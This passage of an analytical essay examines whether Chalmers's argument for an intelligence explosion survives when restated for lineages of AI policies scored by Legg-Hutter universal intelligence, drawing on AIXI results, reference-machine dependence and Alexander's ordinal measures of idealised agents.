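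In the final model the environment also does the agent's computing. Separate actions and observations disappear, and the history becomes a sequence of agents, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. The value of a sequence is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum covers every agent πₜ that might come next, and ρ gives the probability that the universe will produce it from what came before. The utility function u assigns a value to the sequence so far, and γₜ sets how much round t counts. The best initial agent π₁ is the program with the highest value up to a certain length, which represents how much code programmers are prepared to write. Later agents may be as large as the universe allows.

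Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The initial agent is a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside may destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. As the automaton runs, the pattern may drift away from the original cells, and the boundary between agent and environment may disappear.

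In this model, a successor both replaces its builder and is part of the environment. The value is still that of the initial program and covers everything that develops from it, so, like Υ, it does not form a rising sequence. Scoring a later agent separately would be harder than before, because one would first have to decide which part of the universe is the agent. Orseau and Ring ask "Who is the agent?" and leave the question open.

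Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that AIXI assumes its future versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility. An agent designing its own replacement in Orseau and Ring's framework would have to convince itself that its future versions will behave well, just as it would for any other part of the environment. It could then use the same methods to compare a radical redesign with leaving its code unchanged.

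The framework's weakness is that it specifies so little. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", the function that stands for the universe. Hibbard objects that they give no way to calculate it, so the framework cannot serve as the basis for a working design. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of an agent inside its world, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

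Wyeth and Hutter examine a smaller change to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts observations and rewards but takes its own actions as given. Their "joint AIXI" uses a single probability distribution for the whole sequence, so the same laws must explain its actions and everything else. They test its beliefs on a trivial environment, where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives that digit as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to this perfect copying falls towards zero as the sequence grows, whereas the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns stays above a fixed positive level. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever pick them itself. They also show that a corrected version of the distribution learns to predict every deterministic environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive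 Intelligence* (2025) treats joint AIXI as an illustration of how this approach fails, as Wyeth and Hutter intended.

Wyeth and Hutter have more confidence in reflective AIXI, an earlier design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. The agent can therefore consider environments that contain agents like itself, which ordinary AIXI cannot. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter consider it an open question how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

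## How must "AI+ will build AI++" be restated for a sequence of policies?

Chalmers already treats each generation as a separate system with its own level of intelligence. His argument therefore fits the case in which each successor counts as a new agent, and restating his premise for policies makes it more precise without refuting it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is purely structural, meaning that AI helps with research that leads to better AI, which then helps with further research, although the phrase can suggest one system that keeps changing. The restated premise requires each agent to score higher than the one before it and to be able and willing to build the next.

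### The induction

Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, which may be a person or a machine, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ, the Greek letter delta. He calls one system significantly more intelligent than another if it leads by at least δ. AI₁ creates AI₂, which is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, AI₂ creates AI₃ on the same terms, and so on. His argument from AI+ to AI++ has three premises:

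- (i) If AI+ exists, so does AI₁.
- (ii) Whenever AIₙ exists, for n of 1 or more, AIₙ₊₁ will follow unless a defeater prevents it.
- (iii) If the series continues without end, there will be AI++.

Premise (i) is true by definition. Premise (iii) holds if enough steps of size δ get from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers notes that they will if δ is a ratio and AI++ requires a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

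Premise (ii) follows from three claims. Two are true by definition, namely that every system in the series is more intelligent than its creator and that a system uses its capacity to create others unless a defeater prevents it. The third, which Chalmers labels (c), is the substantive claim that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could create.

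Suppose AI₀ has an intelligence of 100 on some scale and creates AI₁ at 110, so δ is 10. By claim (c), AI₁ can create a system at least 10 points above anything AI₀ could create. AI₀ created AI₁ at 110, so AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, at 120 or more. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can create one at 130 or more.

Claim (c) assumes the proportionality premise (Chalmers's "proportionality thesis"), which holds that design capacity always rises at least in proportion to intelligence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, each much smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series because every system must lead its creator by at least δ. That answers McDermott's formal point, but if the gains do shrink in this way, eventually no new system will lead its creator by δ, and claim (c) will be false. Chalmers wrote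 that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered him a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that it would. It is unclear whether anyone could train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better. The capacity of the human brain may also limit the gains. Chalmers says AI design may differ from teaching in these respects, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot make an explosion likely.

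### Intelligence and the capacity to build it

Chalmers also gives a formal version, which separates a system's intelligence from its capacity to create intelligent systems. A parameter G, such as intelligence, assigns a positive number to every system. A second parameter, G′, is the highest value of G among the systems that a given system can create.

G strictly tracks G′ if a system with a higher G than another always has a G′ that is higher by at least the same ratio:

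G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b)

A system with 10 per cent more intelligence can then create systems with at least 10 per cent more intelligence. Chalmers calls G self-amplifying, relative to a starting system, if the starting system can create something with a higher G than its own and if G strictly tracks G′ downstream. The systems downstream are those that descend from the starting system through a series of creations in which G always rises. If G is self-amplifying relative to human beings, the argument runs as follows, with AI₀ standing for us:

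1. AI₀ can create AI₁ with G(AI₁) = δ · G(AI₀), where δ is now a ratio greater than 1.
2. Because G strictly tracks G′, AI₁ has at least δ times the building capacity of AI₀: G′(AI₁) ≥ δ · G′(AI₀).
3. AI₁ is one of the systems that AI₀ can create, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). It follows that G′(AI₁) ≥ δ · G(AI₁).
4. AI₁ can therefore create AI₂ with G(AI₂) ≥ δ · G(AI₁), and the same steps apply to AI₂.

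If δ is 1.1, a series that starts at 100 rises to at least 110, 121 and 133 over the next three generations, and it reaches 100 times its starting value within 49 generations.

Whether strict tracking holds depends on the scale, because it compares ratios. If successive systems score 2, 4, 8 and 16, each doubles the score of its creator. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, their scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the ratio between neighbours falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33. Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument succeeds for one measure, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled measure. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuition for the conclusion to mean AI far beyond human intelligence. Choosing Υ as the measure settles the scale but does not show that the scale is suitable.

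Other writers on AI draw a distinction similar to the one between G and G′. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the intelligence explosion, defined recursive self-improvement as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks.

### The premises for policies

Υ can take the place of G. Let Υ′ be the highest Υ of any policy that an agent is able to create. If there is a limit to the length of the programs the agent can write, it has a finite number of candidates, so one of them has the highest score. The claim that AI+ will build AI++ then becomes five claims:

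1. Some agent builds an agent with policy π₁, and Υ(π₁) is higher than the score of any human being.
2. In the world where it operates, and with the resources it has there, the agent with policy π₁ is able to build one whose policy π₂ scores at least δ times as much, for some stated ratio δ greater than 1.
3. It does build such an agent.
4. Claims 2 and 3 also hold for π₂ and for each later policy, for as many generations as the argument needs.
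5. Multiplying the score of π₁ by δ that many times is enough to reach AI++.

The proportionality premise is meant to establish claims 2 and 4. If π₁ scores δ times as much as its builder, strict tracking implies that π₁ can build a policy that scores δ times as much as π₁, and the same holds for π₂. Claim 3 assumes no defeaters. In claim 5, neither δ nor the number of generations can be chosen freely, because no policy scores above 1.

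Υ provides only the scores in these claims. It does not specify the world in which an agent builds, what the agent can build there, whether it would build it, or whether its successor could continue.

### A world in which to build

Υ measures an agent's performance across all computable environments, but the agent has to build its successor in one world, with particular tools. An agent whose only possible actions are chess moves cannot write a program, however high its Υ. With a keyboard and a processor to run its code, the same agent might build an excellent successor.

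The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that AI could never reach AI++ because a machine equivalent to an ordinary computer could never create one that computes what ordinary computers cannot. Chalmers replied that AI++ need not be such a machine, since mice and Einstein may both be equivalent to ordinary computers and still differ enormously in intelligence. He added that the theory of computation only rules out an AI creating a more powerful machine from its internal resources and its digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can simulate, an AI could send out a series of computable instructions that use those processes in the surrounding world to assemble the more powerful machine.

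Two agents with the same policy have the same Υ, but Υ′ also depends on their resources. In a year, a fast implementation of the policy may test ten times as many designs as a slow one and find a better successor. A test of the proportionality premise therefore has to give the agents it compares the same resources. Otherwise, a later agent might build better successors only because it has more processors. In an actual lineage, resources can rise or fall from one generation to the next. Even if building capacity is proportional to intelligence when resources are equal, a lineage may stop because its latest member has too little memory or time.

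Chalmers admits that the line between a system being prevented from using a capacity and never having had it is blurry, and he gives resource limits as a borderline case. He considers this unimportant for his purposes. But when a shortage of processors leaves an agent without a successor, how the shortage is classified determines which of the restated premises is false. If it means that the agent lacks the capacity, claim 2 is false. If it counts as a defeater, claim 2 may be true, but claim 3 is false.

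*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the whole research system, rather than a single agent, as the unit that improves. This system includes the AI models that do research and the processes that generate, evaluate, train and deploy their successors. An increase in capability raises research productivity, but only part of the potential gain may reach the next system, and it arrives after a delay. As the amount of work grows, human review, experimental capacity or the need for secure execution can each hold the process back. Under these conditions, a builder's Υ could rise a great deal with little effect on the next system.

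### The best successor and the likely one

Chalmers defines G′ by the best system that an agent has the capacity to create. He specifies in a footnote that a system with a capacity will exercise it if it is sufficiently motivated and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. Without this condition, bare possibility would count as capacity. An agent that types random characters has some chance of producing any program up to a given length, including the best one, so it would have as much building capacity as the most skilful designer working under the same limit. The condition excludes this agent because it would almost always fail.

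Most real design falls between certain success and pure luck. Suppose that each time an agent designs a successor, it has a one in a hundred chance of producing a policy that scores 0.8 and otherwise produces one that scores 0.4. Its best possible score is 0.8 and its average is 0.404. If it can make a hundred attempts, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, but it must also test the candidates to recognise the good one. Its building capacity therefore has no definite value until someone specifies how many attempts it gets, how it can compare the results, and how probable success must be.

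Small chances of failure accumulate along a lineage. If each generation succeeds with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the probability of ten successes in a row is about 0.35. For all 49 generations in the earlier example, it is about 0.006. The odds improve if a builder can try again after a failure, but retrying also requires time and resources.

A single failure also doesn't show that the capacity is missing. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats a similar question using computability theory, which studies what procedures can solve in principle. A task is beyond a given resource, such as a body of stored information, if no procedure with access to that resource can solve it. An agent may therefore have the resource and still fail because it uses the wrong procedure. But the existence of another procedure that would have worked is little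 help to a particular agent under a deadline. The restated claim 2 is more demanding than the computability claim because it concerns what the agent itself can do.

### Willingness to build

An agent may be able to build a better successor and not do so. Chalmers allows for this with what he calls defeaters, which must prevent systems from using a capacity they have. They can be motivational, such as disinclination and active prevention, or situational, such as disasters and resource shortages. He does not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, since that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. If AI+ turned out to be unable to build anything better, his argument would be wrong, because an inability is not a defeater.

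Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. AI+ systems might be disinclined to create successors because people designed them that way, or because they were intelligent enough to see that successors were not in their interests. Ring and Orseau's survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code, would be an extreme case if a successor had to replace it. One reply is that a single AI+ that greatly values creating more intelligent systems would be enough to produce AI++. Chalmers accepts that this may be right if that system is the first AI+. If others come before it, they may be able to control it and prevent AI++.

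Ability is harder to distinguish from willingness for policies, because an ability that an agent would never use makes no difference to its policy. Suppose one agent knows how to design an excellent successor but refuses after every possible history, and another doesn't know how and gives exactly the same refusals. In Legg and Hutter's theory they are the same agent, because they act alike after every history.

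One can define an agent's "capacity" here by what it builds in a test environment that asks for a successor and rewards the agent according to the successor's score. An agent that builds only for such a reward passes the test but may never build anything in the world where it actually operates, which would be a motivational defeater. The test still misses an agent that knows how to build a successor but refuses even for the maximum reward.

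### A successor that cannot build

A high-scoring successor continues the lineage only if it can also build a successor of its own. Suppose agent A scores 0.5 and can build agents that score up to 0.6. It builds B, which scores 0.6, and B builds C, which scores 0.7.

| Agent | Its own score (Υ) | Best score it can build (Υ′) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.65 |

C has the highest score, but any agent it builds will score lower than C, so scores stop rising with C. B might have designed C to learn very quickly in simple environments, which carry the most weight in Υ, and saved memory by leaving out B's own knowledge of programming. Leaving out that knowledge could lower C's score only slightly but greatly reduce its ability to build other agents.

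Claim (c) fails at C. If δ is a difference of 0.1, the claim implies that C can build an agent that scores 0.8, because B could build one that scores 0.7. Strict tracking fails one generation earlier, at B. B scores 1.2 times as much as A, so strict tracking requires its building capacity to be at least 1.2 times A's 0.6, or 0.72, but it is only 0.7. B still builds a better successor, because an agent needs only a building capacity above its own score to improve on itself. Strict tracking is therefore sufficient for a lineage to continue, but not necessary.

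If B still exists, it could try another design. Suppose it can also build D, which scores only 0.66 but can build agents that score up to 0.8. A builder that always chooses the highest-scoring successor would choose C, even though the lineage through C stops at 0.7. Inheritance therefore has to be a separate condition. The builder must be able to create a successor that has both a high score and enough building capacity, and must choose to create it. In Chalmers's formal version, strict tracking guarantees that successors inherit building capacity, because a system with more G always has proportionately more G′.

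D's building capacity of 0.8 means that D can build an agent that scores 0.8, but that agent might be no better at building than C. For improvement to continue, D would need the capacity to build a successor that can build, and that successor would need the same capacity.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* includes a condition of this kind. A successor may be able to solve a task on its own that its predecessor could solve only with outside support, but it can lose the ability to solve another task. To count as having kept everything else, it must also give access to whatever its predecessor could compute. The theory does not guarantee that every successor in AI development will meet this requirement.

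A lineage also has to pass on the willingness to build. If C had B's programming ability but no interest in using it, the series would still end. Chalmers suggests that values may persist from one generation to the next. On his view, if people build AI that values scientific progress, it will be natural for that AI to build successors that value it too. An agent with such a goal has a reason to pass it on, but an agent that builds a successor only to do one job does not, and it may prefer a successor that does the job and builds nothing.

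### Weaker premises

Chalmers allows the premise to cover only systems with some property φ, provided that people can create an AI+ with φ and that each system with φ can create a more intelligent one that also has φ. He does not think proportionality has to hold for all possible systems or without end. This version also covers inheritance, because φ includes the ability to pass φ on. The premise can hold even if many high-scoring policies are poor builders, as long as one line of good builders exists. Whether any real system has such a property is an open question.

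He also notes that the premise needs to hold for only one value of δ, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps fewer than a hundred. A system far less intelligent than a person could start the series if it could create a better system with the same ability. He considers humans the clearest example of a system that can amplify intelligence in this way, by creating AI+, but is unsure whether less intelligent systems could do the same.

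Another weakening removes intelligence from the argument. G can be any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and H a different capacity that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. G loosely tracks H if a high enough G guarantees any chosen level of H. H then rises if G explodes, even if G has to increase a thousandfold for H to increase a hundredfold. With δ at 1.1, a thousandfold increase in G takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold increase. G and H can also amplify each other, in which case neither has to be able to amplify itself on its own.

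For policies, it may be reasonable to let G be programming ability and H be Υ. Each agent would build a better programmer, and Υ would rise as a result. The premise that G amplifies itself is then easier to believe, because building a successor is closer to programming than to succeeding across all computable environments. The link between G and H is harder to defend, since a lineage of ever better programmers might improve at little else. Chalmers recognises this as a possible obstacle. He thinks that a capacity for design would correlate better with the ability to create systems that have H than with H itself. For example, good designers need not be happy, but they might be good at creating happy systems, which could be offshoots from the main line of descent.

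### Turing as evidence for proportionality

To support proportionality, Chalmers writes that even among humans, relatively small differences in design capacity seem to produce large differences in what people design. His one historical example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average human would design nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the expected growth in intelligence would have to continue through many generations, so the claim that it will happen needs strong evidence. Thorstad objects that the Turing example samples only one moment. A sceptic can accept that proportionality held at some time in the history of computing and still deny that it will hold throughout a long series of improvements. The moment is also favourable, because researchers in the early years of a field have not yet used up the easier ideas.

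Thorstad also objects that the example shifts between intelligence and design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. Chalmers's own weakening permits the whole argument to use design capacity instead, but Thorstad thinks the example would then fail too. It is not obvious that Turing's machines could design other systems at all, or that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person was small. His achievements could be evidence that it was very large.

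The restated premises give two further reasons to discount the example. First, Turing had mathematical training that most people lacked, so the comparison does not hold resources equal. Second, Chalmers needs both proportionality and a builder that can surpass itself. The example bears at most on proportionality, because an early computer running the programs of its day would, like Deep Blue, have had a low Υ, far below Turing's.

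A partial reply is that Chalmers needs proportionality only for a limited class of systems and a limited number of generations. But a single early case cannot show that it holds for even that many generations. Thorstad's criticism of the example therefore seems correct, but it removes one piece of evidence for proportionality and does not show that proportionality is false.

Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have offered other arguments. *Rebooting the Singularity* distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and finds the arguments for the weak version considerably more forceful. It also defends the possibility of strong growth, using empirical evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions under which it could occur. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, agrees with him that the notion of intelligence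 is too vague for tight arguments but thinks the best case does not depend on it. If investment in AI makes the equivalent of a researcher's year of work cheaper quickly enough, total research output could grow faster than the difficulty of further progress, even if each improvement is harder than the last. This argument replaces a single agent's ability to build with the output of a whole research effort, and adding more agents with the same Υ could raise that output.

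## Can each successor score higher than the one before?

Successors can keep scoring higher without end, but they cannot keep gaining by a fixed percentage, because no policy has a Υ above 1. A lineage that starts at 0.2 and gains 10 per cent a generation reaches 0.92 at generation 16 and would pass 1 at generation 17. A lower start or a smaller percentage gain would only delay reaching that limit. Strict tracking, under which the capacity to build agents rises at least in proportion to intelligence, therefore cannot hold for Υ throughout an endless lineage whose first agent can build one that scores higher than itself. Chalmers's argument requires only enough steps to reach AI++, so it depends heavily on how far below 1 people score.

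### The room below the ceiling

If AI++ means 100 times the intelligence of the most intelligent human, that human must have a Υ below 0.01. Ratios on this scale are also awkward because an environment that always gives the maximum reward adds the same amount to every agent's score, which moves the ratio between any two agents closer to 1. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose the weights so that a policy acting at random scores 1/2. On that version, no agent can be even twice as intelligent as a random policy, and no machine can score 100 times as high as a person who does better than chance.

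For every program there is another with a higher score, so a series of successors can keep improving without end. No program can equal AIXI's top score, but Leike and Hutter prove that programs can come arbitrarily close to it. Such a program stores a table of AIXI's actions after every history of up to k rounds, then repeats a single action forever. If k is large enough, the later rewards count for so little that the repetition hardly affects the score.

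However, a better program may exist without anyone being able to write it. No general procedure can fill in the table, and the table grows very quickly. With two possible actions and two possible responses from the environment, there are more than a million histories of ten rounds. If no member of a lineage can write a program above a certain length, there are only finitely many candidates, so scores must eventually stop rising.

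Hutter asks whether a ceiling on intelligence rules out an intelligence explosion. He first imagines a world that consists only of noughts and crosses. Optimal play is easy to learn there and nobody can improve on it, so intelligence could not explode even if computers became enormously faster. Chess also has an optimal strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but the search takes too long to be practical. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

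Suppose the optimal chess program has an intelligence I of 1, and at each time t before 1 the best available program has an intelligence of t. Their intelligence approaches 1 in a finite time without exploding. Hutter then measures the same programs by 1/(1 − I). Programs with intelligence 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 score 10, 100 and 1,000 on this scale, and the scores tend to infinity as t approaches 1. He calls this a mathematical singularity that probably involves no real explosion of intelligence. The original scale seems more plausible to him because a program at t + 0.001 is only slightly better than one at t.

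Chalmers conceded that rescaling a measure can make his argument fail. Hutter's formula has the opposite effect, turning shrinking gains into tenfold ones. One can rescale any series of rising scores so that each is 10 per cent above the last. Such rescaling never changes which of two agents scores higher, so it cannot affect whether a successor outscores its builder. But a claim about the rate of growth means little without an independent reason for choosing the scale.

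Hutter also suggests that tiny differences near the ceiling could have large effects. In a society of agents close to AIXI, a minute lead in Υ might decide which agent survives or holds power, as a split second can decide a winner-take-all race. He admits that the analogy is weak. Υ also adds up performance over all computable environments, while these agents compete in only one, so an agent could owe its lead to environments quite unlike that society and still lose.

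Nobody knows how close people are to the upper limit of intelligence. Hutter doubts that they are close but cannot rule it out. If they are, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but not incomprehensibly so, and people might follow what the machines did by replaying a recording in slow motion. If people are far below the limit, they could still experience something very like an intelligence explosion. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit.

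### Rising for ever without reaching AI++

Each successor in an endless series can score higher than the one before while the total gain stays small. Chalmers describes diminishing returns in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. From a score of 100, such a lineage goes to 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9. The scores keep rising but never exceed about 121.4, so the lineage would reach AI++ in five generations if the threshold were 120, but would never reach it if the threshold were 130.

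On a scale without a ceiling, scores can grow without limit even if each gain is smaller than the last. Suppose that generation n adds 10/n per cent, so that the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent and so on. The score eventually passes every number, but it takes more than 600 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to grow a hundredfold, so for practical purposes this series also fails to reach AI++.

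A ceiling on scores does not always keep AI++ out of reach. Suppose the maximum score is 1, people score 0.2, and each successor closes a tenth of the gap between its builder's score and 1. The first successor scores 0.28, a gain of 40 per cent, but by generation 20 the gain has fallen to about 1 per cent. The lineage reaches AI++ in generation 20 if AI++ begins at 0.9, but never reaches it if AI++ means five times the human score, because that would be a score of 1.

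The argument for an explosion therefore holds only if the threshold for AI++ lies below the limit of the series and successors can reach it in a feasible number of generations. If a mouse scored 0.1 and the most intelligent human 0.2, Chalmers's comparison with a mouse would put the threshold at 0.3. If the human scored 0.6 instead, the threshold would be 1.1, which no agent can reach. These scores are invented, and nobody can say which case is closer to the truth because nobody can compute Υ exactly.

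Chalmers uses the term "structural obstacles" for the ways in which intelligence might fail to amplify itself, and he regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of them. Even so, he expects that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence-related abilities would bring intellectual breakthroughs, and that the next increase would then be well over 10 per cent. If there is a ceiling, increases can keep growing like this only for a while. He adds that a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. Perhaps it would, but he does not count speed alone as intelligence, so the lineage might still never reach AI++.

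A lineage could also stop at a local maximum, a design that no small change improves even though much better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this is less likely because designs can vary in so many ways, which leaves many ways to improve. A designer can also notice a promising kind of design that is quite different from the current one and switch to it directly, which he calls "hill-leaping".

### The choice of reference machine

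All these scores assume one fixed set of weights, which depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes the complexity of any environment by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. This does little harm in sequence prediction, because the bound on the number of errors also changes only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that this guarantee does not extend to agents, because an agent that relies on its initial weights may never explore enough to discover that they are misleading.

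Their results require rewards between 0 and 1, a finite number of possible actions, observations and rewards, and discounting that gives all the rounds together a finite total weight. Every computable environment must have a positive weight, and the weights must add up to at most 1. Under these conditions, three results bear on a lineage:

- Whatever machine AIXI uses for its own calculations, there is another machine on which AIXI scores as close to 0 as one likes, while the best policy scores as close to 1 as one likes.
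- For any policy that a program can follow, there is a machine on which it scores as close as one likes to the best possible score. This includes the policy of doing nothing.
- If only the first m rounds count, there is a machine on which every policy has the same score.

Leike and Hutter prove the result about AIXI by giving nearly all the weight to one environment, which gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take and the maximum reward forever if it is not. They make an arbitrary policy score highly by using an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy and gives no reward forever after any departure from it. On the machine where all policies tie, each program begins with m bits that alter the agent's actions. Every string of m bits has equal weight, so on average the agent's choices make no difference to its rewards. This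 proof requires m to be fixed in advance, so it no longer works if the agent's lifetime increases and the machine stays the same.

The button environments used earlier show how the ranking of a builder and its successor can reverse. The builder always presses left and scores 0.5 across the two environments, while the learner whose code it writes scores 0.95. A third environment also lasts ten rounds, and the first press earns nothing. Pressing left in the second round earns the agent 0.1 in that round and every later one, whatever it does next, while pressing right in the second round leaves it with nothing for the whole environment. The builder earns 0.9 here. The learner switches to right after its unrewarded first press and earns 0.

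| Weight of the third environment | Builder's score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

The two original environments share the remaining weight equally. When the third environment's weight exceeds 1/3, the builder outranks the learner, although neither agent has changed.

The ranking of nearly any two policies can be reversed in this way. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that leads two policies to a point where they act differently, then gives one the maximum reward from then on and the other nothing. They also prove that one can add weight to any single environment and scale down the rest without breaking the rules for weights. Together, these results imply that either the builder or the successor can score higher, depending on the weights. This requires only that the two act differently at some point after a history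 that both could produce, while there are still rewards that count.

The same construction proves that any policy that does better than another in one computable environment does worse in some other. By Häggström's standard, a more intelligent agent must do at least as well as the other on every dimension of intelligence. If every computable environment counts as a dimension, no agent is more intelligent than another.

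A claim that a successor outscored its builder is therefore incomplete unless it names a reference machine, and a claim about a whole lineage must use the same machine for every generation. Otherwise, someone could make almost any series of agents appear to improve by changing the machine at each step. An agent that models its successor on AIXI must also choose a reference machine for it, and Leike and Hutter show that with a bad one, even AIXI would score close to the minimum by the original measure.

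These machines are arguably contrived. Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, and on the machine that makes all policies tie, even the shortest program has more than m bits. Perhaps every sensible machine ranks a good learner above a policy that ignores its observations, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a sensible machine. One proposal requires that the machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. This limits the bias but leaves open which machine should be the standard.

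It may not limit the bias enough, either. Suppose the machine that punishes any departure from a chosen policy has to keep AIXI on that policy whenever the policy's expected reward exceeds 0.001 of the maximum. According to Leike and Hutter's bounds, this machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The standard machine needs more extra bits to imitate this one, because the program has to describe the policy, but a policy of doing nothing has a very short description.

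In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) also criticizes the weights. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the few at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's Υ. He proposes comparing agents by an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. An ultrafilter, a rule from mathematical logic, determines which sets of environments are large enough to win. The margin within an environment does not count, so multiplying its rewards by 10,000 does not change the result.

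This method puts all agents in a consistent order and avoids the problem of scale because it assigns no numbers. For the same reason, it cannot express a gain of 10 per cent or a threshold 100 times the human level. The order also depends on the choice of electorate, so a successor may beat its builder under one electorate but not under another. Alexander accepts this because different electorates might measure different kinds of intelligence. The method is not a practical test, since mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist but cannot produce one.

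### A measure on which scores fall

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) scores agents by what they know instead of by the rewards they earn. On this measure, a builder that knows enough about its successor always scores higher than the successor. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) gives a less technical version and applies it to lineages.

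The scores are ordinals, numbers that extend counting beyond the finite. The smallest infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander looked for a definition that would capture the ability to write programs that can themselves write programs, to any depth. In his definition, a program has an ordinal if all its outputs are programs that have ordinals, and its ordinal is the smallest one greater than all of theirs.

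| Program | Output | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | The program End | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | The program Print('End') | 2 |
| A loop that prints End, then repeatedly puts its last output inside another Print command and prints the result | The three programs above and all those that continue the pattern | ω |
| A program that prints the loop | The loop | ω + 1 |

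The program End qualifies because it has no outputs that could fail the test. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it knows to qualify. So an agent that knows that the loop qualifies scores at least ω + 1.

These agents are highly idealised. They know all the logical consequences of what they know. Alexander counts a statement as known if the agent would eventually produce it when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows. An agent is truthful if everything it knows, in this sense, is true.

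Alexander argues that this score measures intelligence because naming larger ordinals requires pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalise. Someone who has written the first three programs must notice a pattern to write the loop, and going much further requires another new idea. No agent can reach the top of the scale, because no program can list exactly the programs that qualify. Such a program would itself qualify, so it would appear on its own list and its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

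On an ordinal scale, a lineage of agents could also improve by the same step forever and still fall short of AI++. Alexander asks whether an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, must eventually overtake every other agent. It must if intelligence is an ordinary number and each step adds at least 1. He sees no reason why this should be true of intelligence, and imagines a master agent that designs better and better agents forever while keeping them all less intelligent than itself. Ordinal scores allow this because 1, 2, 3 and so on never reach ω.

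Alexander's main theorem concerns a truthful agent X that creates a truthful agent Y and knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. Under these conditions, X has the higher score. His proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that someone tells Y to spend eternity listing the programs it knows to qualify. Y is itself a program, so there is a program P that outputs exactly the same list.
2. X knows Y's code and can therefore write P, for instance by pasting the code into a program that simulates Y carrying out this order. X does not have to run P.
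3. X knows that Y is truthful, and so knows that every program on the list qualifies. P then qualifies by definition, and X knows this too.
4. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than those of all the programs on the list, which is Y's score. X's score is greater than the ordinal of every program that X knows to qualify, including P, and is therefore greater than Y's.

For example, Y might recognise each program that the loop prints but never recognise that the loop itself qualifies. Y's score is then ω. X can write a program that lists everything Y recognises, and X recognises that this program qualifies, so X scores at least ω + 1.

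A lineage of this kind can be extremely long, but it must end, because no series of ordinals can descend forever. For example, the first step down from ω lands on a finite number, and if that number is a million, at most a million steps remain. Alexander points out that this conclusion does not depend on accepting ordinals as a measure of intelligence. The conclusion is only that there is no endless series of agents in which each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. He presents the results as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but allows that they do not entirely rule one out.

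### What the parent has to know

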